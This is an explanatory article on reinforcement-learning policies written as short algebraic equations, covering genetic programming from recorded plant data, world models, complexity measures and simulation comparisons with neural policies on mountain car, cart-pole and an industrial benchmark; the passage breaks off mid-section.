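# Reinforcement-learning policies written as algebraic equations: performance, generalisation and safety assurance

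## Policies, recorded data and what it means to generalise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical reward it receives after each action, without being shown the correct action. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible in the long run. The result is a policy, a rule that maps the state of a system (the position and speed of a vehicle, say) to an action (how hard to push, and which way). Engineers would call this a controller or a control law.

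A neural policy is a neural network that computes the action by passing the state through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions. An equation policy is a short algebraic formula over the state variables and a few constants. Such formulas are common in industrial control. *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) cites a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper. In that survey, 97% of the regulatory controllers had the "PID" form, a sum of three terms that depend on the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. Engineers have traditionally tuned such controllers by hand. The newer idea is to have a computer find the whole formula, including its structure, from data.

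### A car in a valley

In a standard toy problem, a car stands in a valley and must reach the top of the hill on the right, but its engine is too weak to climb the slope directly. It has to back up the opposite slope first and use the momentum from coming down. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) uses a version in which the state consists of two numbers, position and velocity, and the action is a force between −1 and 1. The reward is −1 after every transition (a step from one state to the next) until the car reaches the hilltop, and 0 from then on.

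To compare policies one needs a single number per run. The return adds up the rewards and gives later ones less weight:

return = r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·r(3) + … + γᵀ⁻¹·r(T)

Here r(1) is the reward after the first transition, T is the number of steps that count, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues discount later rewards because they are more uncertain, and they set γ by choosing how much weight the last reward should have. For the mountain car they took 200 steps and a final weight of 5%, which makes γ about 0.985. Since no reward here is positive, we can flip the sign and call the result a penalty, where lower is better. A car that collects −1 on its first 50 steps and then stays on the hilltop has a penalty of about 35. With 100 such steps the penalty is 52, and if the car never arrives it is 63. A policy's overall score is its average over a set of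 starting states.

One policy for this problem has a single symbol: action = velocity. It pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. A force along the direction of motion always adds energy, so, ignoring friction, each swing carries the car higher than the last. Anyone can see from the formula that a car at rest exactly on the valley floor gets no push and stays there. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, this policy drove the car up the hill, though longer formulas did so in fewer steps.

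The neural policy trained for the same task has two hidden layers of ten neurons and 130 connection weights. It too reaches the top from every starting state in the test set. One can compute its output for any state, but it is hard to tell from the weights whether the network works by adding energy to the swing, or whether there is some state in which it stops pushing.

Position and velocity fully describe the state of the toy car. Real machines rarely have a sensor for everything that matters, so a policy has to work from a window of past measurements. The Siemens researchers built a simulated plant, the industrial benchmark, to reproduce such difficulties. Its window holds six measurements at each of 30 time steps, and an equation policy can use any of these 180 numbers. Some of the resulting formulas therefore include terms such as the value of a control setting three steps earlier.

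### Learning from a recorded batch

In textbook reinforcement learning, the learner starts with an arbitrary policy and improves it by trial and error, which is a poor idea on a power plant or in a vehicle. But plants often have logs of whatever controller has been running. Each entry records a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state, and a fixed set of such entries is called a recorded batch. Offline, or batch, reinforcement learning learns a policy from the batch alone.

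Hein and colleagues had wind and gas turbines in mind, where control is split into two layers, and this split affects what "safety" can mean. Experts design dedicated controllers that handle the low-level control and guarantee safety and stability. The learned formula would replace the layer above, where operators mostly rely on default strategies and personal experience.

A batch records what happened under the old controller. To estimate what a new policy would do, the Siemens group first fits a world model, which predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and action. Deriving such a model from physics is often infeasible for high-level control. They then run a candidate policy in the model, feeding each predicted state back in to predict the next, and add up the rewards. For the mountain car, the world model consisted of three small neural networks that predicted the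 change in position, the change in velocity and the reward. They were trained on 10,000 transitions from random driving. This method can reject bad policies without running them on the real system, and it doesn't require a formula for the reward, since the model can learn that too.

The world model in these experiments is a neural network even when the policy is an equation, so an engineer can read the policy but not the model used to select it.

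Two things can go wrong with the simulator. One is thin coverage, meaning that the batch contains little of the state and action space. The model's predictions are guesses wherever there are no records. The other is model exploitation. A search that tries many policies against an imperfect model tends to find some that score well because of the model's errors, which do not exist in the true system.

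### Counting symbols

Hein and colleagues measure how short a formula is by counting its symbols, each with a weight. They took the weights from Eureqa, a commercial program for symbolic regression (fitting a formula to data when both its structure and its constants are unknown).

| Symbol | Weight |
|---|---|
| Variable or constant | 1 |
| Plus, minus, times | 1 |
| Division | 2 |
| Logical "and", "or" | 4 |
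| tanh (an S-shaped function), absolute value | 4 |
| "If" | 5 |

Take the cart-pole problem, in which a cart on a track must keep a hinged pole upright by moving left and right. The 2020 comparison by Hein and colleagues gives this evolved law:

force = 6.98 × pole angle + 2 × angular velocity + cart position + 0.94 × cart velocity

It has four variables, three constants, three multiplications and three additions, so its complexity score is 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 13. The one-symbol mountain car policy scores 1.

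The neural mountain car policy would have a complexity score of 1,581 if it were rewritten as a formula of this kind, far more than its 130 network weights. This is partly because the formulas are trees, which cannot share parts, so each first-layer neuron's output must be written out in full wherever the second layer uses it. This repetition exaggerates the gap in complexity between the network and the algebraic policies. The score also depends on how a formula is written, so 3x scores 3 while x + x + x scores 5. The weight given to each symbol is a convention, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that the experts who will receive a policy could set these weights according to which symbols they are willing to accept.

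Formulas with lower penalties are usually more complex, so the Siemens method returns a set of formulas instead of just one. This set, called the Pareto front, contains the policies that no other policy beats on both complexity and penalty. The engineer then chooses how much complexity to accept for better performance.

### Four meanings of "generalise"

The 2017 paper concludes that simple equations seem to "generalize better on new system states". That word can refer to at least four different things:

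- transfer from the world model to the true system;
- new starting states inside the region that the batch covers;
- regions of the state space that are absent from the batch;
- changed dynamics or a changed task, such as a heavier load or a different target.

Evidence that a policy generalises in one of these senses is not evidence that it generalises in another. A policy that exploits a flaw in the world model may do well from a thousand new starting states inside that model and still fail on the machine. Another may work on the machine in ordinary operation but behave erratically at a speed that the logs never contained. Even within the last item on the list, a policy can generalise to one change and not to another. The one-symbol mountain car policy should survive a change in the car's mass or the exact shape of the hill, because the energy argument depends on neither. But if the task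 becomes parking on the valley floor, the formula has the wrong sign and would have to be negated.

The main experiment of Hein and colleagues tests the first two meanings of generalisation together. They evaluated the finished policies on the true dynamics and from a different set of starting states, so when an equation beats the neural policy, the result alone does not show which change hurt the network. They attribute the network's weaker performance to its having exploited inaccuracies in the world model, which is a claim about transfer.

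For regions absent from the batch, the argument for algebraic policies is instead that an expert can read off what a formula will do there. This should make inspection easier, but the formula may still do the wrong thing. For example, the 2020 paper reports a controller for a physical cart-pole, learned from about 17,000 transitions recorded while a person drove the cart with a game pad. One of its terms has 0.65 plus an earlier angular velocity in the denominator, so the formula divides by zero when that velocity is −0.65, and the term can become enormous near that value. Anyone who reads the formula can spot this, but has to find out separately whether the cart ever moves that way.

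The same paper includes one small demonstration on a changed task. After 200 steps of a simulated run, the cart's target position moved, and both the evolved law and a PID controller followed it. This is an easy test because the physics is the same at the new position, and the plot shows only one run.

### Readable, small, verifiable

People also tend to conflate "small", "readable" and "verifiable", which are different kinds of claim about a policy. A policy is small if its complexity score is low, which anyone can check by counting. It is readable if a person can work out from it what the system will do, which has to be tested with people. It is verifiable if somebody can prove a statement about the policy and the system together, for instance that the pole never falls from a given set of starting positions.

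Most of the literature measures how small a policy is and treats that as interpretability. Hein (2019) openly acknowledges this in his thesis, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Policies by Evolutionary Computation*. He uses Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim's scheme, which separates tests with real users on real tasks, tests with people on simplified tasks, and formal proxy measures that involve no people. He places his own methods in the last group and relies on earlier work for the view that people can read equations. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) also uses proxy measures, for "simulatability", meaning how easily a person could step through the policy's computation.

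Even a short formula can be puzzling. In the 13-symbol cart-pole law above, the cart's position has a plus sign, so a cart right of centre gets an extra push to the right, away from the centre. This is correct, because the push tips the pole back towards the centre, and the cart then returns to the centre as it moves to catch the pole. A control engineer knows this, but to most other readers the plus sign would look like a mistake.

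Formulas can also be long. *ReShap* (2026) writes policies for a simulated moon lander as weighted sums, one of which has a constant and eight weighted inputs. That sum would score 33 by the Siemens weights, and it covers only one action. A reader can see that vertical speed has by far the largest coefficient, but would find it much harder to picture what the lander does when all eight inputs change together. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020) raises the same doubt about linear policies with many inputs, especially when few coefficients are zero.

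Writing a policy as a formula helps with proof, because one can differentiate it, integrate it and use it in further calculations. *Optimal control via reinforcement learning with symbolic policy approximation* (2017) lists this alongside readability as a benefit. Treating the two as separate seems right, since software can prove some properties of neural policies that nobody could follow by eye. But a proof must also cover the system the policy controls. If the only description of that system is a neural network fitted to logs, the proof is about that network rather than the system itself.

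There are still good reasons to want a readable policy. Hein points out that engineers can almost never test an industrial system completely, so they cannot list every bad output in advance. He adds that a learner sometimes finds a loophole in the reward and scores highly with behaviour nobody wanted, which he expects to be easier to catch in a readable policy. The 2017 paper says that safety concerns are easier to address if people fully understand the policy and how it generalises, but it did not test whether people have that understanding.

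### From Koza to Siemens

In a 1992 book, John Koza introduced genetic programming, a search method that keeps a population of programs or formulas, selects the better ones, and recombines and mutates them. According to Hein and colleagues, people have used it to create rule-based policies ever since, and in 1999 Shimooka and Fujimoto evolved equations for the force that balances a pendulum on a cart. The early work depended on resources that a plant operator rarely has, such as a custom scoring function designed by an expert or, in Gearhart's 2003 study of a strategy game, an exact simulation.

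In *Policy search in a space of simple closed-form formulas*, Maes, Fonteneau and colleagues (2012) aimed for interpretable policies, which they defined as ones a person can write down with few symbols. They counted the symbols in the shortest formula that gives the same behaviour, so 3x and x + x + x are equally simple. Each formula rates every available action, and the policy takes the action with the highest rating. They listed all formulas of up to six symbols, removed duplicates, and tested the rest (over a million for a bicycle-balancing task), giving more trial runs to those that had performed well so far. The method needs unlimited access to a simulator and, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, does not handle continuous actions. On most of their test problems the formulas did worse than an established method with a less readable policy, which Maes and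 colleagues called a familiar antagonism between performance and interpretability.

Unlike the earlier work, the 2017 Siemens method, genetic programming for reinforcement learning (GPRL), learns from a recorded batch, allows continuous actions, and evolves its formulas instead of listing them all beforehand. The reported results also differed, with short equations often beating the neural policy on the true dynamics. Equation policies have since become a recognised family, and *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats them separately from programmatic policies, which are small programs that may also contain conditions and loops. According to the survey, finding the best formula in the whole space is generally considered NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method for it is known. GPRL instead keeps the best formulas that its evolving population reaches.

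## How genetic programming turns recorded data into an equation

GPRL first fits a world model to the recorded batch and then evolves formulas that control this model well. It needs no examples of good control. According to Hein and colleagues, even a random policy can generate the batch if it explores enough.

### Fitting the world model

For the cart-pole, the world model has to predict four numbers: the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the cart's position and velocity. As with the mountain car, Hein and colleagues give each variable its own neural network, which receives the full current state and the action and predicts the change by the next step:

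next angle = current angle + predicted change in angle

They observed that using separate networks and predicting changes makes the model more accurate on many problems. Predicting changes makes particular sense for the cart-pole, where a step lasts 0.025 seconds. The pole's angle barely changes in that time, so a network that predicted the angle itself could get close by copying its input, without learning much about the physics.

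The batch contained 10,000 transitions from random pushes. Hein and colleagues used 80% of them to adjust the networks' weights, 10% to choose the best weights from training, and the last 10% to measure the error on unseen transitions. Another fitted function estimates the reward from the predicted next state. The reward is 0 while the pole is close to upright and the cart is close to the centre, −1 once the pole has fallen or the cart has left the track, and −0.1 otherwise.

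A model that predicts one step accurately can still drift over a hundred steps, because in a simulated run its slightly wrong predictions become its next inputs. In *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor*, Hein and Labisch (2021) therefore trained the world model of a simulated chemical reactor to minimise its average error over the next ten steps. On validation data, the error in predicted temperature grew from 0.019 to 0.026 (on a normalised scale) over those ten steps, which they considered adequate.

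### Scoring a formula

With the model in place, GPRL can score any formula. It starts a simulated run from each of a fixed set of starting states and averages the returns:

fitness(π) = (1/N) · [w₁·R̃(s₁, π) + … + w_N·R̃(s_N, π)]

Here π is the policy, s₁ to s_N are the starting states, and R̃ is the discounted return of a run, calculated from the world model's predicted rewards. The weights w can make likely starting states count for more. If they all equal 1, the fitness is a plain average.

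All formulas are evaluated from the same starting states, so none scores higher just because it was given easier ones. The method does not need the gradient of the fitness, so it can handle discontinuous rewards and formulas that contain "if".

### Evolving the population

GPRL stores each formula as a tree. In the tree for 7 × angle + cart position, the plus sign is at the root. One branch leads to a multiplication sign with 7 and the angle below it, and the other leads to the cart position.

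The first generation consists of random trees. To grow each one, the program picks a random depth of at most 5, places random operations at the inner points, and puts variables or constants between −20 and 20 at the ends. It also picks a separate depth for each side branch. Hein explains that without this step, the first trees would be uniformly small and the population would converge too early.

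Every later generation has the same mix:

- 45% are offspring of two existing formulas (crossover);
- 30% are new random trees;
- 10% are simplified versions of existing formulas;
- 10% are copies with slightly different constants;
- 5% are unchanged copies.

The program uses tournaments to choose which formulas to cross over or copy unchanged. In each tournament, it draws three formulas at random and selects the one with the highest fitness. A mediocre formula can still be selected if the other two are worse, so the current best formulas do not immediately fill the population.

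Crossover cuts a branch from each parent and swaps the two. Suppose the parents are these cart-pole formulas, with complexity scores of 5 and 7:

- 7 × angle + cart position
- 2 × angular velocity + 0.9 × cart velocity

If the program cuts "cart position" from one and "2 × angular velocity" from the other, the offspring are:

- 7 × angle + 2 × angular velocity
- cart position + 0.9 × cart velocity

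The offspring with the two pole terms pushes the cart in the direction the pole leans, and pushes harder if the pole is falling fast. It nearly matches the first two terms of the 13-symbol law quoted earlier. The other offspring has no pole terms, so the pole soon falls. Crossover swaps parts of equations without checking whether the result makes sense, so it produces both, and the simulated runs then show which one works.

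Simplification replaces parts of the equation that the program can calculate in advance. For example, (3 + 4) × angle + 2 × angular velocity becomes 7 × angle + 2 × angular velocity. The policy behaves exactly as before, but its complexity score falls from 9 to 7 and its tree becomes one level shallower. Because tree depth is limited, this makes room for a more useful branch later.

GPRL adjusts constants by taking the best formulas at each complexity level and adding Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to their constants. The noise has a standard deviation of 10% of the constant, so a 7 usually lands between 6.3 and 7.7. GPRL accepts the best of the altered copies only if it scores higher than the original. This works as a local search around a good structure, but it practically never corrects a constant's sign, because that would take a draw ten standard deviations from the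 mean. The right sign has to come from crossover or a new tree.

GPRL records the best formula it finds at each complexity level and returns these formulas at the end. The tournament compares only fitness, so without this record a good short formula could disappear from the population as soon as longer ones did slightly better.

The table below gives the settings for the three test problems. Its last column is the product of the other columns and excludes the extra runs for testing altered constants.

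| Problem | Formulas per generation | Generations | Starting states | Steps per run | Simulated steps, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 20 billion |
| Cart-pole | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 billion |
| Industrial benchmark | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 billion |

Hein and colleagues used larger populations and more new random trees than earlier work. When they tried smaller populations over more generations, the search very often settled on a mediocre solution too early, probably because the formulas had become too similar. Large populations also suit modern computers, which can score a generation's formulas in parallel but must process the generations one after another. They stopped at 1,000 generations because they found no substantially better formulas after that.

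### Choosing from the Pareto front

An engineer choosing from the Pareto front usually looks for the point where extra symbols stop paying off. In the reactor study by Hein and Labisch, the penalty hardly improved beyond complexity 10. After talking to process experts, they picked a formula of complexity 9, which adjusts the temperature setpoint of the existing PID controller:

setpoint = T₃₀ − 2 × (T − S) − 1

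T is the reactor's current temperature, T₃₀ its temperature 30 seconds ago, and S the temperature that the operator wants, all on a normalised scale. (If one multiplies out the bracket, the complexity score rises to 11.)

An engineer can check a formula like this by working out what it does in specific situations. If the reactor is too hot, T − S is positive, so the setpoint goes down, as it should. If the temperature has been exactly right for 30 seconds, the formula gives S − 1, which is about 6.5 kelvin below the target. This is plausible for a reaction that gives off heat.

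Comparing several searches also helps. Hein and colleagues ran GPRL ten times on each problem. On the cart-pole, the resulting formulas had the same variables and the same ratios between coefficients, and often differed only by an overall factor. This suggests that the pattern is not an accident of one search. However, all ten searches used the same world model, so they would also produce the same pattern if it existed only in that model. Small differences in penalty along the front may be smaller than the model's error, so an engineer shouldn't read much into them.

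### Copying a neural policy instead

A simpler way to get a formula is to train a neural policy, record its actions in many states, and fit a formula to those actions by symbolic regression. Hein and colleagues used this as their comparison method. They ran the neural policy on the world model, collected 70,000 to 100,000 pairs of states and actions, and evolved formulas to minimise the difference from the neural policy's actions. Scoring a formula this way requires no simulated runs, so they could use populations of up to 10,000. The approach did nearly as well as GPRL on the mountain car but failed on the industrial benchmark.

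A small example shows how a formula can match the recorded actions closely and still fail as a controller. Let x be the deviation of some system from its target. Without control it grows by 10% per step, and the action u is simply added:

next x = 1.1x + u

The policy to copy is u = −0.6x, which halves the deviation at every step. Starting from x = 1, the recorded states are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and after ten steps x is practically zero. We can compare two candidate formulas on a recording of 100 steps.

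| Formula | Average action error | Result when it controls the system |
|---|---|---|
| u = 0 (do nothing) | 0.012 | x passes 100 within 50 steps |
| u = −0.6x + 0.1 | 0.1 | x settles at 0.2 |

The do-nothing formula has an error about eight times smaller, because in nearly all the recorded states there was nothing left to correct. Half of the correction in the recording takes place in the first step, but that step has only 1% of the weight in the average. When the do-nothing formula controls the system, the deviation grows and the system moves into states that the recording doesn't contain, where errors did not affect the fit.

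GPRL would reject the do-nothing formula because it performs badly in simulation. Imitation can still be reasonable if the original controller is known to be good and the recording covers the states where precision matters. Hein and colleagues suspect that, in their case, the neural policy's output may also be too nonlinear for a short formula to fit. One response is to divide the state space into regions and fit a separate formula in each, so that each formula can be fairly simple. *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees* (2025) does this for model predictive control, a method that solves an optimisation problem at every step to find the next action.

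### Formulas for the value of a state

One can also evolve a formula for how good a state is, and derive the action from that. The value V(x) of a state x is the return that the best policy would collect from there. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(x) = the maximum over all actions u of [reward + γ·V(next state)]

The controller uses a model to predict the reward and next state for each available action, then takes the action with the largest bracketed value.

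Kubalík, Žegklitz and colleagues (2019), in *Symbolic Regression Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, tried three ways of finding such a formula. The most obvious method, evolving V until both sides of the equation agree, failed on most of their problems. They think this is because the unknown formula appears on both sides. Value iteration avoids this by starting with V = 0, using the previous formula to calculate the right-hand side at each sampled state, and fitting a new formula to those numbers. This is ordinary symbolic regression with fixed targets, and they repeated it 50 times. The third method, policy iteration, uses the previous formula to pick the best action in each state and then fits V to the rewards that follow.

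One version of value iteration found a fully successful formula in 28 of 30 runs on a pendulum that has to swing up and balance, but no method did so in more than 5 of 30 runs on a double pendulum.

These experiments also confirm that a good fit does not reliably predict good control. For a motor with friction, the direct method had a median Bellman error (the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation) of 0.30 and a median success rate of 0%. Value iteration had a larger error, 2.57, but succeeded in all 30 runs. Kubalík and colleagues noticed that the pendulum needs a very precise V in certain regions of the state space, while a rough V was enough to position a steel ball with magnets.

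Value formulas seem less useful than equation policies to someone who wants to read them. The pendulum formula has far fewer parameters than a neural network (100 against 122,101), but it takes up about a dozen lines, which is too long to understand at a glance. It also only rates states, so the reader still has to work out which action follows. The method requires the outcome of every candidate action in each sampled state. A plant's log records only the action the old controller took, so here too an operator would have to fit a world model first.

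### Where the search can fail

GPRL cannot detect thin coverage or model exploitation, the two weaknesses described earlier. The error on held-out transitions is of limited help because those transitions come from the same batch and don't include states that the old controller never visited. Hein and colleagues mention Gaussian process models as an alternative to neural networks. These give a confidence level for each prediction, which could at least show where the model is unreliable.

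The number of possible formulas also grows very quickly with the number of inputs. There is only one way to choose four different variables on the cart-pole, but there are about 42 million ways with the 180 inputs of the industrial benchmark, before counting the choices of operations and constants. A search with 1,000 formulas over 1,000 generations scores roughly a million candidates. It can still succeed if many of the inputs are near-duplicates, such as the same measurement one step apart. Kubalík and colleagues had a related problem with the states they sampled on a regular grid. They used 961 states for the single pendulum and 14,641 for the double pendulum, where a run took around 24 hours on a desktop computer.

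The search can only combine the functions and operations it is given. GPRL's set has no sine, for instance, so a policy that needs one would have to approximate it with other functions. Adding more functions makes the search space larger. Hein and Labisch instead restricted the set to arithmetic and time delays of up to 50 seconds, all of which were available in the plant's control software. This made the resulting policy easy to install but ruled out policies with "if" conditions.

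### Newer search methods

Some recent work speeds up this kind of search by running it on graphics processors (GPUs). GPUs are good at doing the same calculation many times in parallel, but formula trees vary in shape. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Population-Level Parallelism in Tree-Based Genetic Programming for GPU Acceleration*, store every tree in an array of the same length so that a GPU can evolve and score a whole population at once. Their program ran up to 18 times faster than the best library for ordinary processors.

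Wu and colleagues also compared population sizes at equal running time. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a population of 200 formulas reached a reward of 5,781, and a population of 5,000 reached 13,863. On a swimming task, the reward rose only from 365 to 372. This supports the Siemens preference for large populations, at least on some tasks. But Wu and colleagues allowed trees with up to 512 symbols, which nobody could read, and scored the formulas in a physics simulator instead of a model learned from logs.

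*Efficient Constant Optimization for Symbolic Regression with GPU-Accelerated Tree-Based Genetic Programming* (2026) improves how the constants are tuned. It replaces random changes with second-order optimisation, which uses the slope and curvature of the error to find better values. This method can be used directly in the imitation route. In GPRL, one would have to calculate the slope through every step of a simulated run. A neural world model makes that possible, but it would help little where the reward is flat apart from a single jump.

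A bigger change is to let a language model propose the candidates. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved programs to land a simulated spacecraft, replacing crossover and mutation with requests to GPT-4o, which received existing controller programs and wrote new ones. The information GPT-4o received about earlier attempts made a large difference. With about 45 requests, a version that included statistics and descriptions of failed landings succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 22% and 16% for two versions without them.

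After about 200 requests, the best program had 59 lines and landed successfully in 70% of attempts, compared with 60% for a neural policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The neural policy had the higher average reward (214 against 144), but Guo and colleagues note that the program tends to either succeed clearly or fail completely. The program is a list of "if" rules for different altitudes, so it is a programmatic policy and not an equation. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) adds visual feedback on the controller's behaviour, and its method matched PPO on two tasks.

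Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, did without an evolving population. In their offline experiments, they gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex a fixed dataset and the source code of the simulated environment, and had it write and revise a controller without any trial runs. They call the source code a "readable world model", in contrast to a neural one. One task was to steer a point mass through a maze and keep it in a goal region. For the final approach, Codex wrote what amounts to an equation policy:

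action = gain × (desired velocity − current velocity) + drag correction × current velocity

The desired velocity points towards the goal and shrinks as the mass gets closer, so the controller brakes if the mass overshoots. Zhang and colleagues found that when the mass was inside the goal region but moving away from its centre, the controller pushed against the motion in 99.87% of recorded states, while the recorded actions did so in 28.64%. A formula fitted to the recorded actions would have reproduced the wrong behaviour in these states.

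Codex's controllers had the best average scores on two kinds of maze and a simulated kitchen, but did worse than established offline methods on walking robots and hand manipulation. On one kitchen dataset, which had few complete demonstrations, the controllers completed all four subtasks in 92% of attempts with access to the source code and 3% without it. The test without source code is closer to the situation GPRL was designed for, because a plant operator has logs but no source code for the plant. The controllers are not always readable. For one running task, Codex used kernel regression, which calculates the action from the similarity between the current state and stored examples.

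Codex could not run its controllers in the offline experiments, so it compared their actions with the recorded ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a controller's agreement with recorded actions doesn't establish what return it will get, a weakness the imitation route shares. Running such controllers on a world model fitted to the log, as in GPRL, would be one way to test them before use.

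## Simulation experiments on the same recorded data

Hein and colleagues tested GPRL on the mountain car, cart-pole balancing and the industrial benchmark, in a study released in 2017 and published in a journal in 2018. Because all three systems are computer programs, the researchers could run each finished policy on the true dynamics and compare the result with the world model's prediction. A plant operator can make that comparison only by installing the policy.

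For each problem, they also trained a neural policy on the same world model that GPRL used. They could then compare this policy with the median equation from the ten GPRL runs at each complexity score.

These are the neural policies that the equations had to beat:

| Problem | Hidden layers | Penalty on the world model | Complexity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Two, with 10 neurons each | 41.0 | 1,581 |
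| Cart-pole balancing | Two, with 10 neurons each | 27.1 | 2,471 |
| Industrial benchmark | One per action, with 20 neurons | 165.5 | 43,617 |

Each problem has its own reward, so the penalties cannot be compared between rows.

### Mountain car and cart-pole

Each recorded drive in the mountain car batch began at rest from a random position on the track. On the world model, the neural policy's penalty was 41.0, slightly better than the median of 41.8 for equations with a complexity score of 5 or more. If every run took equally long, the car would reach the hilltop after about 63 steps with the neural policy's penalty and 65 with the equations' median penalty.

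The imitation formulas performed nearly as well as the GPRL equations on the true dynamics. Hein and colleagues do not claim that the equations outperform the network.

The mountain car is too easy to separate good methods from mediocre ones. In his thesis, Hein repeated the experiments and counted any penalty up to 43 as a success. The one-symbol policy, action = velocity, had a penalty of 42.87 on the world model, so it counted as a success.

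Cart-pole balancing is harder. The policy can push the cart with a force of up to 10 newtons in either direction, and a run lasts 100 steps, or 2.5 seconds. On the world model, equations with a complexity score below 5 did much worse than the neural policy. At scores of 13 and above, the median penalty was 27.5 or lower, close to the neural policy's 27.1.

On the true dynamics, however, the median equation beat the neural policy at complexity 11 and above. The imitation formulas were worse than the GPRL equations at almost every complexity and varied much more from run to run.

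Hein and colleagues think the network did worse on the true dynamics because it had exploited errors in the model, and that the equations generalise better "because of their rather restricted structure". The paper plots the results on the true dynamics but gives no numbers, so it is hard to tell how much better the equations did.

### The industrial benchmark

The industrial benchmark does not copy any particular plant. At each step, the policy can change three settings, velocity, gain and shift, which all range from 0 to 100. Velocity can change by at most 1 per step, gain by 10 and shift by 5.75. Moving velocity across its full range therefore takes at least 100 steps, the length of a whole run.

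A fourth quantity, the setpoint, represents something the operator cannot control, such as the wind speed or the demand for power. The setpoint and the three settings determine how much the plant consumes (of fuel, say) and how much it wears out, which the benchmark calls fatigue. The reward combines the two:

reward = −consumption − 3 × fatigue

Consumption and fatigue respond to the actions in opposite ways, so the policy has to balance the two. Some effects of an action appear only after a delay. The plant is also noisy, and the noise level depends on the plant's state, which is partly hidden.

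The world model consists of two recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one time step to the next. One predicts consumption and the other fatigue. The settings do not need a learned model because they follow directly from the actions.

Hein's thesis includes this policy, which has a complexity score of 29:

- change in velocity = −v₄ − 0.96
- change in gain = 0.41 × f₁ + f₄ − 0.59 × p + 0.77
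- change in shift = −4.05 × h₃ − h₄ + 2.26 × p + 0.9

In the equations, v is velocity, f is fatigue, h is shift and p is the setpoint. Subscripts show how many steps in the past a value was recorded, so v₄ is the velocity four steps ago. All the variables are normalised so that 0 is the average in the recorded data.

The first formula implies that the policy raises the velocity when it is below about 37 and lowers it when it is above, whatever the setpoint. The second formula increases the gain after a period of high fatigue. The third moves the shift towards a value that depends on the setpoint, about 55 for an average setpoint and about 75 for a setpoint of 100. Other GPRL runs produced similar rules. For example, in the policies with complexity scores from 21 to 29, the formula for shift always combined the setpoint with the shift from two to four steps earlier.

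In the 2017 study, the median equation did worse than the neural policy on the world model. The equation from one of the ten runs did slightly better than the network, which surprised Hein and colleagues because a network has many more parameters to adjust. On the true dynamics, the median equation beat the neural policy at complexity 11 and above, and Hein and colleagues again conclude that the network had overfitted the world model.

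A score of 11 leaves fewer than four symbols for each of the three actions, about enough for a rule like the one for velocity above. This suggests that moving the settings towards well-chosen fixed values gives most of the achievable performance on this benchmark, despite the delays and the hidden state.

To imitate the neural policy, Hein and colleagues fitted a separate formula to each of its three actions, then combined the formulas to minimise the total error at each complexity score. The resulting policies performed far worse than the GPRL equations on the true dynamics.

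### Eight methods on one cart-pole batch

In 2020, Hein and colleagues compared GPRL with seven other methods on cart-pole balancing. All eight used the same batch of 10,000 transitions and had no access to the true system until the final evaluation. Three of them, including GPRL, produce policies that are meant to be readable:

- GPRL evolves equations.
- One fuzzy method uses a fixed number of if-then rules with gradual conditions, such as "if the pole leans right, push right", and tunes their parameters.
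- Another fuzzy method evolves the rules themselves, including which variables they use.

Two methods come from classical control theory:

- The PID method uses one PID controller for the pole's angle and another for the cart's position. The researchers tuned both by hand in simulated runs on the world model.
- The linear-quadratic regulator starts from a linear approximation of the system, which they fitted to the batch. It then calculates the linear control law with the lowest cost, where the cost is a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared forces.

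The remaining three are hard to read:

- The neural policy is a network whose weights they trained by particle swarm optimisation, a search in which many candidate solutions move through the space of possible weights and are drawn towards the best ones found so far.
- Online planning has no fixed policy. At every step, it searches for the best sequence of future actions on the world model, carries out the first action, and starts again.
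- Neural fitted Q iteration trains a network to estimate the value of each action in each state, and takes the action with the highest value.

The table lists the penalties, sorted by performance on the true system. The PID and linear-quadratic regulator figures are for single controllers, and the others are averages over ten runs. The penalties are on a different scale from those in the 2017 study.

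| Method | World model | True system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules, tuned | 1.82 | 2.69 | 0.87 |
| Equation (GPRL) | 1.88 | 2.71 | 0.83 |
| Fuzzy rules, evolved | 1.81 | 2.80 | 0.98 |
| Neural policy | 1.83 | 2.83 | 1.00 |
| Linear-quadratic regulator | 2.23 | 3.01 | 0.78 |
| PID | 2.03 | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Online planning | 1.25 | 4.20 | 2.95 |
| Neural fitted Q iteration, best version | 2.71 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
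| Neural fitted Q iteration, final version | 15.0 | 15.5 | 0.5 |

The "best version" is the one that performed best on the world model during training.

As in 2017, the neural policy performed better than the equations on the world model but worse on the true system. The equations' lead on the true system was only 0.12, or about 4%, but it is probably not due to chance, since the standard errors (which measure how much an average varies by chance) were 0.03 for the equations and 0.003 for the network.

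The lead could come from bringing the cart to the centre slightly faster or from avoiding a very rare fall. These are quite different for safety, but the average penalty does not distinguish between them. With this experiment's reward and discount factor, a run in which the pole falls immediately has a penalty of almost 32. One such fall in 100 runs would raise the average by about 0.3, more than twice the difference between the equations and the network.

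Online planning was the clearest case of a method that did well on the world model but badly on the true system. Its penalty was by far the lowest on the model but more than tripled on the true system, where even the hand-tuned PID controller did better.

The linear-quadratic regulator produced this law:

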